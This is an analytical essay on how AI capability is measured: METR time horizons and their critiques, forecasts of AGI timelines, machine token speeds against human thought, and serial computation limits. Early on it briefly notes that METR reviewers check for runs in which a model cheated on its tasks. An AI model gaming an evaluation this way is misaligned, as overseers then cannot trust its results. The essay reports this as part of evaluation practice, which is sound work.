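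According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the machine. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers find a fault in 4, 8 and 16 hours and a fourth gives up, METR ignores the failure and takes the cube root of 4 × 8 × 16, which makes this an 8-hour task. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, and that METR used an expert's value for those.

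Next, METR runs the model on every task six times, in a harness that lets it write and run code. A program scores most of the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. METR fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the model's record. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds fall by $\beta$. The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

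For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes about 2.45 doublings, over which the log-odds of success fall from log 4, or 1.39, to zero. So $\beta$ is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565, and $\alpha$ is about 4.01. With these values, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks, 26% of 8-hour tasks and 9% of 40-hour tasks.

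Extending the curve in the other direction, to 99% reliability, would give GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute, far short of two hours. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may be much more likely to succeed on some of those tasks than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so much of its unreliability came from tasks it couldn't do at all.

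Nguyen and Fithian object to the formula's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in a model's success rate can also move its horizon a long way, which is a reason to be cautious about GPT-5's 25-minute horizon.

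### The latest horizons

METR's estimates rose about fourteenfold in the first year.

| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones, since 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months,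 becomes about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The doubling time has shortened. Ziegler and colleagues put it at about seven months for the period since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found 196.5 days for the whole period, but only about 131 days for models released since 2023. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that too low and expected more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

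The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks had become too easy to show the limit of the model's ability. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In January, only five of the 31 tasks rated at over 8 hours had completion times measured from people who had done them. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added tasks that take people far longer.

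The human times are a source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to estimate the effect. If METR's timings were off by as much as one professional typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts, such as the fourth engineer's, would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

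METR's tasks also differ from most work in that they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR expects horizons in other fields to range over several orders of magnitude. Its agents (models that act through a harness) did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than relying on an automatic check. The November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

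Time horizons may be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements. Real workloads may also include requests that nobody could fulfil. Still, a 33-fold gap is far larger than the errors in human timing that ErnestScribbler found, and it is in the same direction as METR's results on messy tasks.

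### What an eight-hour horizon means

When a model has an 8-hour horizon, the 8 hours are the time a human expert needs for the task, so they measure the task's difficulty. The model might need 20 minutes or two days. METR says explicitly that an 8-hour horizon does not mean the model can work by itself for 8 hours.

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that is four times as fast finishes an 8-hour task in two hours. METR gives no exact times because they vary greatly with the harness and the company running the model. It attributes the speed largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. They also write code faster. But an agent that takes fewer actions may not reason less, because it can reason at length before a single action, such as running a program.

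For software tasks at least, the agents' speed supports Ngo's guess that a machine that can do a task at all will usually do it cheaply enough. But METR's statement covers only successful runs. METR also limits the tokens and time for each run, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Within those limits, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the calculation ignores how long the machine takes. A model that found the fault in 80 hours would get the same credit as one that found it in one hour, if METR let it run that long. Neither the time horizon nor t-AGI requires the machine to be as quick or cheap as the human, though some other definitions do.

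An 8-hour horizon doesn't make a model an 8-hour AGI. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and requires the machine to beat most experts, while METR's tasks are mostly software and a 50% horizon allows the machine to fail half the time. METR's human experts have years of professional training but have never seen the project before, so METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in 2 hours. An engineer who has maintained a program for ten years might find a fault in one hour that would take a newcomer eight. This is Byrnes's objection, and METR responds by writing tasks that require no inside knowledge. That makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the knowledge that makes experienced staff valuable.

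### Whether any horizon amounts to AGI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that uses "AGI" for TED-AI, has tried to estimate the horizon needed for a more limited milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that early in 2026 he lowered his median estimate of the 80% horizon needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) thought it unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The doubt is greater for AGI, because an Automated Coder only has to write software.

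Even a very long horizon might not be enough to establish AGI, because METR's measure uses tasks that somebody has already specified. A model could complete half of all programming tasks that take a human a year, or even ten years, and still be bad at deciding which program a company needs.

A model could also be so capable that it has no 50% horizon, because its success rate never falls that low but levels off at, say, 70% however long the task. In 2023 Kokotajlo predicted something like this in reply to Ngo, who had guessed that t would grow about tenfold every year and a half. Kokotajlo guessed that t would be 5 seconds in 2023, 2,000 seconds in 2026, and infinity in 2027. He reasoned that machines good at tasks of moderate length would soon manage much longer ones, and that they would speed up AI research in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues report that people still disagree strongly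 about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that the answer can change a forecast enormously.

An infinite horizon, however, requires more than matching human experts. The people METR hires also fail some of its tasks. If they fail more often as tasks get longer, a machine that matched their success rate at every length would have a finite horizon.

Cotra doubts that time horizons still make sense once tasks take several weeks. Several people couldn't usefully split the hour-long job of debugging one failing test, but in a month-long software project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, and Cotra suspects that most projects lasting years are similar bundles of shorter tasks. If that were entirely true, machines that could reliably do 80-hour tasks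 could handle projects of any size, with some of them managing the others. Cotra thinks it probably isn't, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which takes group size into account, as Ngo's (t,n)-AGI does.

The time horizon AGI needs therefore depends on how much long work a single mind has to do without splitting it into shorter tasks. Ngo put the limit at about a year, and Cotra suggests it could be as short as two weeks for much of software. Byrnes's lidar research is a difficult case for both, because it involved a month of forming new concepts, and a manager could not have divided up that work before anyone had the concepts.

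Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that uplift was 2 in August and would have to reach about 20 for an Automated Coder. The group is less uncertain about the required uplift than about the equivalent time horizon, although both methods gave similar dates. Unlike the time horizon, uplift also depends on how fast the AI works. An assistant that takes 80 hours to do a job that takes a human 8 hours saves an engineer much less time than one that takes an hour.

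## How fast machines think: sequential steps and parallel work

Saying that a machine thinks faster than a human could mean that its chips have a higher clock rate, that it does more calculations per second, or that it finishes a chain of reasoning sooner. By clock rate, a computer is at least ten million times as fast as a brain. By calculations per second, one good chip and one brain are about equal. If each word counts as a step of reasoning, the machine is tens or hundreds of times as fast.

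### Clock rate

Most language models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while a neuron fires between 1 and 100 times a second. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) explains that comparing these two rates is misleading because a single tick is too short for any useful work. On the A100, a GPU made by NVIDIA, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest it takes 200 to 350.

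A neural network's work consists mostly of matrix multiplications, in which the chip combines two large grids of numbers. Even the smallest takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One that is large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a typical model with about 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, each of which needs the result of the one before:

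$$200 \times 100\ \text{microseconds} = 20\ \text{milliseconds per token}$$

At 20 milliseconds per token, the chip can generate 50 tokens a second for one answer, with about 28 million clock ticks for each token. The tokens in an answer must be generated one after another, but the chip can work on many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so its total output may be thousands of tokens a second.

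Erdil's figure is for an operator who wants to keep the chip busy. If each of the 200 multiplications took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. A large network's multiplications are too big to finish that quickly on one chip, but an operator could spread the work over many chips and let each sit partly idle. Fifty tokens a second is therefore closer to an economical speed than to a physical limit.

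A reader replied that the firing rate of neurons is just as poor a guide to how fast people think, and Erdil agreed. Others defended the clock comparison as a guide to what future hardware might do. A chip gives off about 100,000 times as much power per cubic centimetre as a brain, so engineers who knew which of the brain's computations matter could perhaps run them much faster. An AI chip engineer proposed building a separate multiplier for every connection in the network, a design that would run about a million times as fast as the brain. A network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as NVIDIA's H100 GPU contains. Erdil objected that the speed of light limits how fast such a large chip could run. A single chip with a million billion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, so its clock could run at only about 300,000 cycles a second.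 The engineer would have used thousands of small chips instead, which keeps the clock fast but makes signals between chips take more clock cycles.

### Calculations per second

Erdil preferred to compare total computation. He estimated that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, roughly the same as an H100, although the brain uses 20 watts and the chip 700. One pass through a leading model of the time took $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ operations, so that much computation could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they were much better at parallel work. By his estimate, all human brains together perform about $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations a second. If AI systems performed orders of magnitude more than that, he would accept that their thinking had become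 faster in an important sense.

One objection was that a chip's rating measures the arithmetic a user can get out of it, whereas the brain's figure is an estimate of what goes on inside. Some other process might reach the same thoughts with far fewer operations. Erdil answered that better software may one day run GPT-4 with a tenth of the computation, but it still makes sense to ask how much it uses today. This answer works less well for the brain, because anyone can measure GPT-4's computation, but nobody knows how many of the brain's operations a given thought requires.

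Total computation also doesn't distinguish one long chain of reasoning from many short ones. In the obscure fault example, machine C is much faster than machine B in operations per second, because its 10,000 copies together complete 12.5 times as many steps an hour, but B finishes seven hours earlier.

### Sequential tokens per second

A model reasons by writing tokens one after another, so the rate at which it writes them is closer to what people usually mean by speed of thought. One reply to Erdil estimated that even at 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 5 lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, which is easily a hundred times what an average programmer writes. Since the model needs no sleep, it could write more than 150 million lines a year.

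Erdil accepted that models write faster than people, and estimated roughly 20 words a second for a model and one for a quick typist. But he thought this 20-fold advantage was far smaller than the ten-billion-fold advantage computers have in multiplying numbers, and that it ignored the quality of the output. A program that picks tokens at random produces them faster than any language model, and a calculator does arithmetic faster than GPT-4, but neither is a faster thinker.

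The reader who had counted the lines of code conceded that models could mostly write only routine code. That concession was large in 2024 but is much smaller now that models can finish software tasks that take a person about a week.

Another reader suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both models and people can do, and estimated that language models were already 10 to 100 times as fast as people on those tasks. Erdil would say only that the machine is faster at those tasks, not that it thinks faster. Being faster at the tasks is enough for a performance threshold, because the threshold concerns tasks. The estimate looks too high for long tasks, since the agents that METR tests are typically only several times faster than people.

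### Token speeds in late 2026

Many leading models still run at close to 50 tokens a second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 69 for the fastest setting of Claude Fable 5.1. Chips have improved since 2024, but developers have probably used much of the improvement to run larger models and serve more people.

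Customers can now buy much more speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of customers. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

Ultrafast uses chips made by Cerebras, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), the main obstacle to speed on GPUs is moving data. A GPU keeps most of a large network's weights (the strengths of its connections) in separate memory and has to fetch them again for each new token. If the weights took up 80 billion bytes and the chip could read 4 trillion bytes a second, fetching them would take 20 milliseconds. That gives 50 tokens a second, the same number Erdil reached by counting multiplications. A Cerebras chip has 44 gigabytes of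 memory on the chip itself, so the weights stay on the chip, and a large network is spread over several chips.

GPUs have become faster too. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that GPT-6 Astra can run on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed, partly because OpenAI used its own models to improve the software. If Astra's standard speed is also about 50 tokens a second, it could reach about 400 tokens a second. Smaller increases are more widely available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* both advertise modes that run up to 2.5 times as fast as standard.

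Models read much faster than they write. Genewein and colleagues note that a language model can take in several books in seconds. All of a book's words exist before the model starts, so the chips can process them together instead of one token at a time. Cerebras now uses GPUs to process the prompt and its own chips to write the answer. According to *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), this split yields five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed.

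Writing tokens 14 times as fast speeds up a whole job by less than that. On GDPval, a set of office and professional tasks, Er reports that Ultrafast completed the work 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If Ultrafast wrote tokens 14 times as fast throughout, writing them took about 88% of the standard service's time. The other 12% went to things like running programs and waiting for tools, and would keep the speedup below ninefold even if writing tokens took no time.

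Physical work can take far more of the time. In one reader's example, an AI does ten years' worth of engine design in a day, and a factory then needs a month to build the prototypes and another month to test them. Ten such rounds take about 20 months, against 100 years for human designers. The project is therefore only about 60 times as fast, even though the thinking is more than 3,600 times as fast.

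### An expert's day in tokens

In an eight-hour day (28,800 seconds), a model writing 50 tokens a second can produce 1.44 million tokens, each of which can depend on all the earlier ones still in its context. At 750 tokens a second, it can produce 21.6 million in the same time, or 1.44 million in 32 minutes. The table repeats this calculation for other speeds, counting a token as three quarters of an English word and assuming no pauses.

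| Writer or speaker | Tokens per second | Tokens in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing quickly (60 words a minute) | 1.3 | 38,000 |
| Person speaking (150 words a minute) | 3.3 | 96,000 |
| Erdil's estimate, 2024 | 50 | 1.44 million |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 52.8 | 1.52 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (implied) | About 54 | 1.5 million |
| Claude Fable 5.1, fastest setting | 69 | 2.0 million |
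| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 21.6 million |

In an hour, a model on Ultrafast writes up to 2.7 million tokens, about a hundred times the roughly 27,000 that a person could type in six hours. Machine B, which goes through a hundred times the expert's steps in one hour, is therefore no longer far-fetched.

Claude Opus 5 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, which takes about 40 minutes, so a chain of 1.44 million tokens would have to be split across at least twelve responses. The harness would have to pass the important conclusions from each response to the next. If the harness dropped a conclusion, the model would have to work it out again.

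### How fast people think

The table's human rates measure how quickly people produce words, and people can usually think of a sentence faster than they can type it. People read faster, at about four words a second, but 50 tokens a second is still around nine times as fast, so Erdil's remark that the two speeds are "not too far" apart understates the gap.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second across many kinds of activity. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A very fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each letter conveys only about one bit because English is so predictable. They arrived at similar figures for speech and for people who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded.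 The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

If each token has four letters and each letter carries one bit, 50 tokens a second is 200 bits a second, or 20 times the human rate of 10 bits a second, and 750 tokens a second is 300 times the human rate.

These ratios compare rates of output, which can be very different from rates of thought. A chess player who considers 30 possible moves for ten minutes and then plays one has conveyed about five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but may have examined hundreds of positions. Tokens are no better as a unit of thought, because a token that may settle the whole question takes one pass through the network, just as the word "the" does. An expert may recognise at a glance something that a model needs 5,000 tokens to work out. So the figures show that machines write much faster than people, but not how many human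 reasoning steps a thousand tokens correspond to.

### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose the engineer looking for the fault has to run 1,000 tests, and the result of each determines which test to run next. If a test takes one second, the search takes nearly 17 minutes. Hiring helpers seems useless, because they can't know which test to run until the previous result comes in.

However, helpers can run possible later tests before the earlier results are known. If every test has ten possible results, one helper can run the first test while ten others run every test that might come second, a hundred run every test that might come third, and a thousand run every test that might come fourth. That takes 1,111 helpers, and the team completes four steps in the time of one. A fifth step would take 11,111 helpers, so Machine C's 10,000 copies would make this search only four times as fast.

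Sometimes a problem that looks like a long chain of steps can be solved in far fewer by working in parallel. For example, each entry in a table might name another entry, and the task might be to follow the trail for 1,024 steps. One helper is assigned to each entry and notes where it leads. Each helper then asks the helper at that next entry where it leads, and so knows the result of two steps. Repeating this from the newly reached entry doubles the number of steps each round, so after ten rounds of asking, every helper knows the result of 1,024 steps.

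A problem is inherently serial if no shortcut of this kind exists. A likely example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeat. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest set a puzzle that required about 80 trillion such squarings, and expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary computer. A faster computer would have helped him, but adding a thousand more like his would hardly have made a difference. Whether a task is serial can also depend on what the solver knows. Rivest could get the answer quickly because he had chosen the large number and knew its prime factors, which allow a shortcut.

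### What a network can compute in one pass

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, describes the limits of a single pass more precisely. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ in one pass if it stores its numbers with limited precision. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each component may take a vote among any number of inputs.

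Keeping track of a ball under one of five cups is probably outside this class. The task is to work out where the ball ends up after a list of shuffles. One can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand shuffles and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, though slowly, so on the usual assumptions no fixed number of layers is enough for every list.

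The theorem doesn't show that a real network with 100 layers must fail on a list of a million shuffles, because such a network could have room for the twenty rounds of pairing. It might still fail if training never led it to the pairing method.

The cup problem becomes easy if the model may write a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list, because it can note the ball's position after each shuffle. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that when the number of written steps may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class $\mathsf{P}$, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than such a power. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that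 about $T$ written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with $T$ components. When they trained small transformers on problems like the cups and the repeated squaring, written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and long sequences of decisions often contain inherently serial problems, so progress on them will require longer chains of computation as well as more parallel hardware. But the theorems apply to exactly defined problems, and whether a research project resembles one of them is a matter of judgment. Instead of simulating a planet's orbit one moment at a time, for example, an astronomer can use Kepler's laws to calculate directly where the planet will be in ten years.

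The theory depends on two assumptions that nearly all specialists believe but that, as of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved. The cup example requires that $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, where $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is a class of problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The general claim that some problems in $\mathsf{P}$ are inherently serial requires that $\mathsf{P} \neq \mathsf{NC}$. $\mathsf{NC}$ contains the problems that parallel computers can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's length, with a number of processors that grows no faster than a power of the length itself.

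Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, among the things that recent models have produced. The hypothesis concerns how quickly any method can solve certain hard logic puzzles. Even a correct refutation wouldn't affect either assumption about serial problems, because a faster method for solving the puzzles wouldn't necessarily be one that can be split among many processors.

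Even a proof that $\mathsf{P} = \mathsf{NC}$ might not help machine C. It would mean that every problem in $\mathsf{P}$ has a fast parallel algorithm, but that algorithm could require $n^{10}$ processors for an input of $n$ symbols. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that is $10^{30}$ processors.

### Better answers take longer

Other things being equal, a larger model takes longer to write each token, because it has more layers to go through or more weights to fetch. Erdil noted that GPT-4 was slower per token than GPT-3.5, but he considered it the faster thinker on any difficult task because it needs less time to reach an answer of the same quality. Some of the difference in speed between models remains on specialised chips. In February 2026, Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reported that Spark, a smaller model, ran at over 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras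 hardware, compared with the 750 that GPT-5.6 Sol later reached. Faster chips let a large model run at a speed that used to require a small one, which is a more accurate description than Er's claim that Ultrafast "resolves this tradeoff" between speed and intelligence.

A model can also give better answers by writing more tokens, which takes longer even if it writes each token at the same speed. A model that writes 6,000 tokens at 60 a second finishes in 100 seconds, while one that writes 60,000 tokens five times as fast, at 300 a second, takes 200 seconds. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists time per task separately from tokens per second. In November 2026, the most capable system in its ranking was Claude Fable 5.2 at its two highest effort settings. The quickest were GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra at their lowest effort settings, averaging 0.6 and 1.1 minutes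 per task.

The operator could therefore speed a model up from 54 to 750 tokens a second to get the same chain of reasoning in a fourteenth of the time, or a chain 14 times as long by the same deadline.

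## Whether a machine that needs longer than the expert has matched the expert

Machine A finds the fault in 80 hours and explains it as well as the expert, who took 8. The case for saying that it has matched the expert rests on three premises:

1. A performance threshold concerns what a system gets done, and Machine A gets the same thing done.
2. Experts take as long as they need. They may spend days or years on a problem, and nobody thinks less of the solution.
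3. Slowness is temporary, because engineers can later run the same machine on faster hardware.

The first premise holds for most work, but some tasks have a built-in deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes three days to produce. Finding a fault has a deadline only if somebody sets one.

The second premise is true of the expert who found the fault. This expert stopped after 8 hours because the job was done, and another 72 hours would have added nothing. A student in a three-hour exam stops because time is up, and might have answered many more questions in 30 hours. A machine that takes 30 hours to get the same mark on that exam has matched only what the student can do in three hours.

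Whether the third premise holds depends on the size of the gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If developers could turn all of that saving into speed, Machine A would catch up with the expert in about 20 months. Some of the saving would only make the machine cheaper. But customers can already buy faster service, and a 5.6-fold speedup like the one Ultrafast achieved on office tasks would cut Machine A's 80 hours to about 14.

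### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists who design tests have long distinguished speed from power. In a pure speed test, such as crossing out every letter "e" on a page, the questions are so easy that nearly everyone would get them all right given enough time, so the score depends on how many a person finishes. In a pure power test, the questions become very hard but there is no time limit, so the score depends on which ones a person can answer at all. Most real exams mix the two. Test designers can estimate how much speed matters in an exam by giving some candidates extra time and seeing how much their scores rise.

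The ten speed sub-tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly speed tests. A definition such as TED-AI, which sets no time limit, reads more like a power test, and a power test doesn't penalize Machine A for taking 80 hours. But a power test removes the time limit for the humans as well as the machine. Ngo's t-AGI removes it only for the machine, so the expert is still timed.

AI evaluators have to make the same choice. In a review of ways to score AI agents, METR (2026) describes one method that compares scores at a fixed budget of time, tokens or money, much like a timed exam. Another compares scores at a "practical plateau", where a larger budget hardly helps, which is closer to a power test. The second method only works if the score levels off. Psychologists can treat a person's score as final because someone who has been stuck on a question for a day usually gives up, but a program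 can keep trying for as long as someone pays to run it.

### A program that tries every proof

Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A very simple program could list every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check whether each one is a valid proof of a given statement. If the statement is provable, it has a proof of finite length, so the program will eventually find one. The program contains no mathematics beyond the rules for checking a proof, and its code might fit on a page.

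On a power test made up of provable statements, this program would get full marks and outscore every mathematician, but nobody would call it intelligent. Under a definition of AGI with no time limit, its results would still have to count as equal to or better than a mathematician's.

In practice the program would prove almost nothing. If the language has 50 symbols, there are $50^n$ strings of length $n$. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have finished all the strings of up to 20 symbols and most of those with 21. A proof of 100 symbols is only a line or two long, but there are about $10^{170}$ strings of that length.

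The counterexample has limits. If a statement has no proof, the program runs forever, and someone watching can't tell whether it is about to succeed. The program also needs a way to check answers automatically. A similar program could look for the obscure fault by trying every possible change to the code until all the tests passed, but it might stop at a change that merely hid the problem. Nothing can check a legal contract or a diagnosis in this way. The program therefore wouldn't meet a threshold that covers most cognitive tasks, but it would distort any part of the threshold that consists of mathematics.

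A defender of Machine A can also point to the third premise, because faster hardware would barely help the program. Even if computers became four times as fast every year, it would take nearly three years before the program could reach proofs one symbol longer in the same time. At that rate, Machine A would close its tenfold gap in under two years. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but it concedes that time matters. The defender now sets a time limit by accepting slow success only when the delay is small enough for engineers to remove.

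### Where to set the limit

The strictest obvious time limit is the time an expert takes, but experts differ. If three engineers find a fault in 4, 8 and 16 hours, METR would count it as an 8-hour task, because it uses the geometric mean. The third engineer, who is an expert by assumption, would then fail under an 8-hour limit. For all three to pass, the limit would have to be at least 16 hours, twice that mean.

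A fixed multiple of the expert's time avoids this problem. With a multiple of ten, Machine A just passes, and the program that tries every proof fails on anything interesting. But the multiple is arbitrary, and it allows more extra time on long tasks than on short ones. A machine would get 50 minutes for a task that takes an expert five. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof, so a machine would get about 70 years to do the same, and few people would wait that long.

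The choice of multiple would change the date of AGI only if many real systems fell between one multiple and another. Few seem to so far, so Machine A is unusual by the standards of 2026. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that current agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, with relatively few tasks they can do only at a higher cost. This concerns money rather than time, but METR's finding that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete suggests a similar pattern for time.

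Ngo suggested measuring a machine's resources by the share of the world's computing power it needs. This would not exclude the program that tries every proof, because it could use a negligible share by running on one laptop for billions of years. A limit on the total number of operations would exclude it, since even a slow computer would eventually reach the limit. That limit would still admit Machine A, which takes only ten times as many steps as the expert. Of the three limits, a multiple of the expert's time is the easiest to apply, because an evaluator needs only a clock and a record of how long people took.

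### Scores as a curve

Any single limit compares the machine and the expert at only one point. METR's review instead describes each by a curve of score against budget. To see what the curves add, suppose two machines and an expert are each trying to make a piece of software run faster, and a judge scores the results out of 100.

The expert starts at 10 points and gains 5 an hour, up to a maximum of 90. Machine D starts at 40 and gains 2 an hour, up to a maximum of 70. Machine E starts at zero and gains 1 an hour, up to a maximum of 95.

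| Hours allowed | Expert | Machine D | Machine E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 44 | 2 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 | 90 | 70 | 95 |

Machine D is ahead until the tenth hour, when the expert overtakes it. The expert's curve has a steeper slope, so each extra hour adds more to the score, and a higher plateau, so the expert's final score is higher however long both work. Machine E has the lowest slope of the three and the highest plateau. A two-hour exam would rank them D, expert, E, and a power test would rank them E, expert, D.

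Suppose that engineers make both machines ten times as fast. Machine D reaches its maximum of 70 in an hour and a half and stays there, so the expert overtakes it after 12 hours instead of 10. Machine E catches the expert after two hours and stays ahead. Faster hardware lets a machine reach its maximum sooner but doesn't raise that maximum, so the third premise is a reason to excuse Machine E's slowness but not Machine D's mediocre results.

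By this reasoning, Machine A has matched the expert at finding the fault. The expert had as long as the job needed, the answer can't be improved, and the delay is small enough that engineers could plausibly remove it. If the task had been to design a new program, the machine might have produced as good a design in 80 hours as the expert did in 8, but the expert might have produced a much better one in 80. For work whose quality can vary by degree, the human should get the longer time as well.

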